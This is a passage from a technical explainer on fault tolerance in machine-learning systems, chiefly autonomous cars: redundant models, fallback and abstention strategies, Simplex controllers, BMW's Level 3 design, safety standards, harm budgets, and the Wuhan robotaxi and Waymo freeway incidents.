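A car can also give its models different inputs. Laboratory for System Dependability's *N-version Machine Learning System*, a summary of work by Machida's group, considers a car that recognises traffic signals with two cameras and two models. The car could run two models on one camera's image, one model on both cameras' images, or a different model for each camera. The best choice depends on which mistakes the models and cameras share. A second camera could help if dirt covers the first lens, but it may not help if the model fails to recognise an overturned truck, because both cameras would show the same truck.

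Machida's test on traffic signs included 45 stop signs. The most accurate network overall missed three of them and another missed four. A simpler network, the least accurate of the three overall, recognised all 45. Shifting, rotating or adding noise to the pictures didn't help the first network recognise any of the three signs it had missed. These changes also made its results much less consistent, and it labelled all four versions of the picture correctly for only 13 of the 45 signs. Using a different model helped more than changing the inputs in this test, but 45 signs are too few to establish which works better in general.

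A check that works on a different principle from the network may share even fewer of its mistakes. The octagon check in Doran and Veljanovska's stop-sign system doesn't learn the shape from photographs, so a gap in the training data can't directly cause it to fail. But it uses edges from the network's first layer, so both could still fail if the sign is blurred or partly hidden. Checks this simple also exist only for objects with a known shape.

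Running different models also catches most hardware errors, since a label corrupted by a fault will rarely match the other model's answer. But it is a poor way to find a defective chip. In the example with a 1% error rate and a correlation of 0.5, the two models disagree on about 12,000 of every million inputs. If a chip corrupts one answer in a million, the operator would have to find it among 12,000 ordinary disagreements. Two copies of the same model with deterministic arithmetic would disagree only on the corrupted answer.

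## What the system does after an alarm

Detecting an error prevents harm only if the system can respond safely and in time. The earlier formula for silent failures, R × p × (1 − c), takes this for granted. If the response works with probability s, the rate of harmful failures is

R × p × (1 − c × s).

Suppose faults occur in a chip at 1,000 FIT (failures per billion hours), 1% of them change the output, and a check catches 90% of those. If every alarm leads to a safe response, 1 FIT remains. If one response in ten fails or comes too late, 1.9 FIT remain. If there is no safe response, the rate is 10 FIT, the same as without the check.

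### Stopping safely and carrying on

A fail-safe system stops when something goes wrong, while a fail-operational system keeps running, usually in a degraded form, such as at a lower speed or with fewer functions. For cars, the goal is often to reach a "minimal risk condition". *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of stopping on the shoulder of the road.

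A chatbot can nearly always stop safely. The server can withhold the answer or run the request again on another GPU, and the user waits a few more seconds. It can also fall back to a smaller, less capable model. But the server has to act before anyone relies on the answer. If it streams the answer token by token, the user will have read the beginning before a check at the end can reject it. If other software has already acted on the answer, for example by making a payment, a correction may come too late.

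A car at 120 km/h travels 33 metres every second. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 69 metres and more than four seconds to stop, and it then stands in a lane where other cars are travelling at 120 km/h. Pulling over is safer, but the car's perception and steering must keep working after the fault until it reaches the shoulder.

An unnecessary emergency stop is dangerous too. At 30 camera frames per second, a check that raises one false alarm per million frames would do so about every nine hours of driving. That rate is acceptable if the car only reprocesses the frame, but not if it brakes hard.

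Designers can make stopping easier by limiting where and how fast the system drives. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. Braking from that speed takes about 17 metres, a quarter of the distance needed from 120 km/h, and the cars behind are also moving slowly.

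Cars that stop where they are can strand passengers in traffic, as happened in the Chinese city of Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. At least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road and couldn't move, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reported that some stood in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of rear-end collisions. GDN Online reported that passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to get out because of the traffic. Gioino (2026) writes that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

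The police were still investigating what they called a "system failure" when these first reports appeared, so the reports don't show whether the cars stopped because of a fallback or because they had none. Stopping in the lane may be tolerable for one broken-down car, but it is much worse when a shared cause stops 100 cars at once.

### Trying again, and moving to another device

The simplest response is to repeat the computation. There is usually time for this even in a car, since one frame at 30 frames per second lasts 33 milliseconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 1.1 metres.

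A defective chip is likely to repeat its error, so the work has to move to another device. A data centre can then quarantine the defective chip, taking it out of service and testing it. In *Special Session*, Angione, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) propose building monitors into accelerators to check for signs of failure during inference and alert the software.

Quarantining a GPU after a single alarm would remove many healthy ones. Suppose one GPU in 1,000 is defective and corrupts one answer in 10,000. Suppose also that the check catches every such error but raises a false alarm on one answer in a million. After one alarm, the chance that the GPU is defective is only about 9%. If a second alarm follows within the next 10,000 answers, the chance rises to about 86%. An operator could rerun the request after the first alarm and quarantine the GPU after the second.

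A car may have only one spare computer, and once it switches to the spare, it has no backup. If the spare has a failure rate of 1,000 FIT, independent of the first computer, its chance of failing within the next minute is one in 60 million. Over a year with 300 hours of driving, the chance is about one in 3,300. The car can safely use the spare to reach the shoulder or a garage, but it shouldn't stay in service for months without a repair.

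### Declining to answer

If the model itself is the problem, the system can abstain, or decline to answer, when the estimated chance of error is too high. The fewer inputs a model answers, the lower its error rate on those it answers should be. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real models with an ideal one that always rejects its wrong answers first. If the ideal model is right on a share *a* of all inputs, it can answer any share up to *a* without a mistake. If it has to answer a larger share *c*, *a*/*c* of its answers are right.

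If a model with 80% accuracy were always more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, it could answer 80% of inputs with no errors, or 90% of inputs with 11% of its answers wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to correctness, 20% of its answers would be wrong however many inputs it rejected.

Real models fall between these extremes. Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall to ambiguous inputs, models too limited for the task, confidence scores that rank some wrong answers above right ones, too little test data, and practical problems such as inputs that differ from the training data. Recalibrating a model, which rescales its confidence to match its accuracy more closely, usually does little to correct the ranking. If recalibration lowers the confidence in three answers from 99%, 90% and 60% to 90%, 70% and 50%, their order stays the same, and the model still rejects the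 third answer first. A better ranking needs new information, for example from the network's internal features or from several models.

In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues measured how many correct answers a system loses in this way. They put a "safety wrapper" around existing classifiers that rejects an answer if a second model flags the input as suspicious or the classifier's confidence is below 80%. The table shows results for a random forest on three tasks. The first three columns of results are shares of all inputs.

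| Task | Wrong without wrapper | Wrong with wrapper | Rejected | Share of rejections that were mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting network attacks | 12.3% | 2.5% | 22.3% | 44% |
| Detecting faults on a metro train | 12.6% | under 0.1% | 12.6% | 99% |
| Detecting errors in software services | 6.2% | 1.4% | 9.2% | 52% |

On the network data, the wrapper removed four-fifths of the mistakes, but more than half of the answers it rejected were right. The metro result is close to ideal. Khokhar and colleagues had left one type of fault out of the training data, and unfamiliar inputs made up about 12% of the test. The classifier got 12.6% of inputs wrong, so it probably failed mainly on the unfamiliar fault, which the input check then detected.

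The confidence check contributed almost nothing to the first two results. On its own, it rejected about 0.1% of the random forest's answers and left the error rate unchanged. With logistic regression, a simpler type of classifier, the same 80% threshold rejected 62% of the answers on the network data. Engineers therefore must set the threshold separately for each model.

How serious a rejection is depends on what the system does next. Khokhar and colleagues compare three kinds of transport. In a traditional railway system, a component that sends nothing for several cycles counts as faulty, and the system stops in a safe state. A car can ignore an unreadable traffic sign in one frame if it recognises the sign soon enough afterwards, but a rejection by its pedestrian detector may trigger emergency braking. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so it has to tolerate the missing answer in some other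 way.

### Handing over to a person

A person can take over if they are paying attention and have enough time. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, the driver watches the road and acts as the fallback. At Level 3, the driver may look away but has to take over on request.

Werling and colleagues show how much an attentive driver changes the requirements. In their example, a simple limiter stops a lane-keeping system from steering too hard for any driver to correct, and the driver handles gentler drift. One lane-keeping failure every 1,000 hours may then be acceptable. That is a million FIT, 100,000 times the 10 FIT that the strictest car-safety grade allows for soft errors in a chip.

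A driver who is reading can't respond as quickly. If taking over requires ten seconds, a car at 120 km/h has to drive itself safely for 333 metres. It also needs a way to stop if the driver doesn't respond. In the BMW framework, the car responds to severe weather or a failed component by either asking the driver to take over or performing a "minimal risk manoeuvre" on its own.

Passengers in a robotaxi depend on remote staff. In *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, City News Service quotes a passenger named Lu, who was stuck for nearly two hours on the Third Ring Road with large trucks passing on both sides. His video showed the car's emergency line repeatedly disconnecting his calls. A support line with enough staff for occasional breakdowns may fail when many cars break down at once.

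### A simpler controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture pairs a capable but untrusted controller with a simple, verified one. A monitor lets the capable controller act as long as the simple one could still recover from any trouble, and switches to the simple one when that is no longer certain. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, so a car's backup might do no more than brake in its lane.

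Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm has to keep balanced upright. A small neural network normally controls the arm. The state x consists of two angles and their rates of change, and the monitor calculates

xᵀPx,

where P is a table of numbers chosen so that the simple controller can recover from any state with a result below 1. When the result reaches 1, the simple controller takes over. The network regains control only when the result falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. In one test, a strong push made the network lose its balance, and the simple controller brought the rod back upright.

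The monitor measures the pendulum, not the network, so the system responds the same way to any network error that pushes the pendulum towards falling, whether the cause is a flipped bit, a deliberate attack or an unfamiliar situation.

The system needs a new command every 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest command from the network arrived after 3.976 milliseconds, only 24 microseconds before the deadline. If the team measured every cycle, 10,000 measurements cover 40 seconds, so a longer run could well produce a late command. The design can handle a late command by switching to the simple controller. The monitor's calculation takes less than half a microsecond.

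A single bad command could still push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. To prevent this, the monitor would have to predict the next state before accepting the command. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction to save time, partly because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. The problem never occurred in their experiments. Both controllers also ran on one chip, which software divided into two isolated parts. This protects the simple controller from a crash or cyberattack in the other part, but not from a failure of the chip's power supply.

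The same team tested the design on a small rover driving down a corridor. The monitor used a lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and ignored the camera. It limited the rover's speed as obstacles came closer and stopped it when one was very near. A person then had to confirm before the network could drive again. This kind of check could help with the overturned truck from earlier sections, because the lidar can measure the distance to a solid object even if the camera network labels it "bird".

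A cautious backup also makes a vehicle less useful. In simulations for *SafetyNet* (2021), a fallback layer reduced a learned driving system's collisions by 95% but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. In one simulated failure, the car was close to the dividing line just as an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, which exposed a flaw in the implementation.

The backup also has to fail independently of the main system. *The Safety Shell* (2023) simulated driving errors in cars with several control channels. Collisions increased in two-channel designs when both channels misperceived the surroundings in the same way. Adding a third channel, even one with limited abilities, helped the car keep driving. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) prefers different algorithms or sensors to copies for the same reason, and applies the Simplex idea to perception, where such errors often begin.

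### Fallbacks in production cars

BMW's Level 3 system works in a similar way. A "comfort channel" combines the data from all the sensors and normally drives the car. Three other channels, based on the camera, radar and lidar, each check whether the car is keeping a safe distance. If at least two of them detect a violation, the car switches to a safe fallback trajectory, so one faulty sensor can't trigger or prevent the switch on its own. The comfort channel can be complicated because safety doesn't depend on it.

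*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) summarises the published safety reports of General Motors and Waymo, the robotaxi company. Both reports describe duplicates of all critical subsystems, separate collision-avoidance systems, and different sensors with overlapping views. A duplicate computer running the same network would also misread the overturned truck, but a separate collision-avoidance system might still stop the car.

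After a mismatch, the lockstep processors in anti-lock brakes leave the braking to the driver. A driverless car has no driver to take over, so a lockstep pair needs another working unit as a backup.

Every fallback adds a switch that can also fail. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* notes that research on safety algorithms usually gives too little attention to failures in the handover between redundant systems. The results for the pendulum, SafetyNet and the Safety Shell come from a laboratory or a simulator, so they don't show how often such switches work on the road. News reports can't show this either, because they rarely cover incidents in which the backup worked.

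### Standards for broken cars and for mistaken ones

ISO 26262 is the main standard for faults in a car's hardware and software. It ranks safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest, by how often a hazardous situation arises, how severe the injuries could be, and whether people could still avoid them. ASIL D limits soft errors to 10 FIT for the whole chip. Li and colleagues point out that the accelerator takes up only part of the chip, so it can use only part of that allowance. The chip at the start of this section, with 1 FIT remaining, would meet the limit.

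ISO 26262 assumes that the car's specification is already safe. In an example from Werling and colleagues, driving into a pothole at full speed isn't a malfunction under the standard if nobody has written down that the car should slow down on a bad road. The standard also expects engineers to fix every error they find, which is impossible for a neural network. A network required to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most one metre, will always fail some test.

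ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by a car's limited perception or poor decisions when nothing in the car has broken. It also covers the situations in which these hazards arise, and requires manufacturers to keep learning from cars on the road. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to machine learning, with more emphasis on the training data and the tools.

Werling and colleagues see a gap in all three standards at Level 3 and above. ISO 21448 recommends turning an acceptable accident rate for the whole car into an error rate for each component but is vague about how, and ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this has already been done. Werling and colleagues have an interest in stressing the gap, since they are presenting BMW's own method for deriving the component rates, but an engineer does need such a rate to know when a pedestrian detector is good enough.

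Waymo's problems in November 2026 show why it isn't enough to consider only faults. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no car crashed in the construction zone. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company later recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

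The regulator objected to how the cars behaved, not to broken parts. If the computers were working correctly, error-correcting memory and duplicate processors would have had nothing to detect. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets, although the order covered only California. Such a restriction is a degraded mode for a whole fleet, but people could impose it only after the cars had made the mistakes.

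### A budget for harm

A model can make mistakes far more often than its hardware fails. If a car's camera network processes 30 frames per second (108,000 an hour) and gets one frame in a million wrong, it makes about 108 million errors in a billion hours. The chip in the earlier example silently corrupts one output in that time.

Few of these errors would cause a crash, because a car doesn't act on one frame alone. Later frames help less the longer an error lasts. Machida's *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* describes this with β, the chance that a model is wrong on a second input when it was wrong on the first. If a model is wrong on 20% of inputs and β is 40%, it gets both inputs wrong 8% of the time, twice as often as if the errors were independent.

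The table applies this to video, using invented numbers and three assumptions. Only errors lasting at least ten frames, a third of a second, can affect the driving. In 0.5% of these cases, the radar or lidar misses the same object, so a two-out-of-three vote misses it too. Finally, 1% of the remaining errors would lead to a collision.

| Per billion hours | Brief errors (β = 0.5) | Persistent errors (β = 0.99) |
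|---|---|---|
| Wrong frames | 108 million | 108 million |
| Errors lasting at least ten frames | 105,000 | 987,000 |
| Radar or lidar also wrong | 530 | 4,900 |
| Collisions | 5 | 49 |

Both networks are wrong on the same number of frames, but persistent errors cause over nine times as many collisions. The error on the overturned truck would be persistent, because the truck looks much the same from one frame to the next. There would also be 20 times as many collisions if the radar or lidar missed the object in 10% of cases instead of 0.5%, perhaps because of heavy rain.

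BMW's method starts from an acceptable injury rate and calculates how often the car may respond wrongly. The injury rate is the product of how often a situation occurs, how often the car responds wrongly, how often that leads to a collision, and how often a collision injures someone. In one example, again with illustrative numbers, a car meets a stationary vehicle partly blocking its lane once every 50 hours. The car always hits the vehicle if it fails to react, and a tenth of these collisions severely injure someone. To keep such injuries to one per billion hours, the car may fail to react only once in two million encounters.

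Testing the whole car against that target would take about two million successful encounters. For driving in general, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimates that direct proof would take more than a billion hours of driving, as much as 3.3 million cars drive in a year. Both works propose testing the sensors separately instead. In an example by Werling and colleagues, three sensors miss a pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively in 1,000 encounters. If they fail independently, at least two of them miss the same pedestrian in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. Testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters to reach the same estimate.

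The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which 1,000 encounters can't establish. If some condition makes two sensors fail at once in one encounter in 10,000, the test would probably miss it, but the true failure rate would be about ten times the estimate. Werling and colleagues call independence a first assumption and later analyse how the sensors' failures depend on each other.

A low average failure rate may not be enough either. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* that a self-driving car should fail no more often than human drivers and pose no "unreasonable risk". They note that the human average includes people who drive drunk or while texting. Under their second condition, a good overall record wouldn't excuse a car that kept making the same avoidable mistake.

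Engineers don't have to add a safeguard for every hazard. In another of BMW's examples, a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead. The engineers accept this risk because the event is so rare that it would cause only 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours even if the car never reacted. Engineers can also leave out a function if it would need a lower error rate than the sensors can realistically achieve, as they do with automatic lane changes in a further example.
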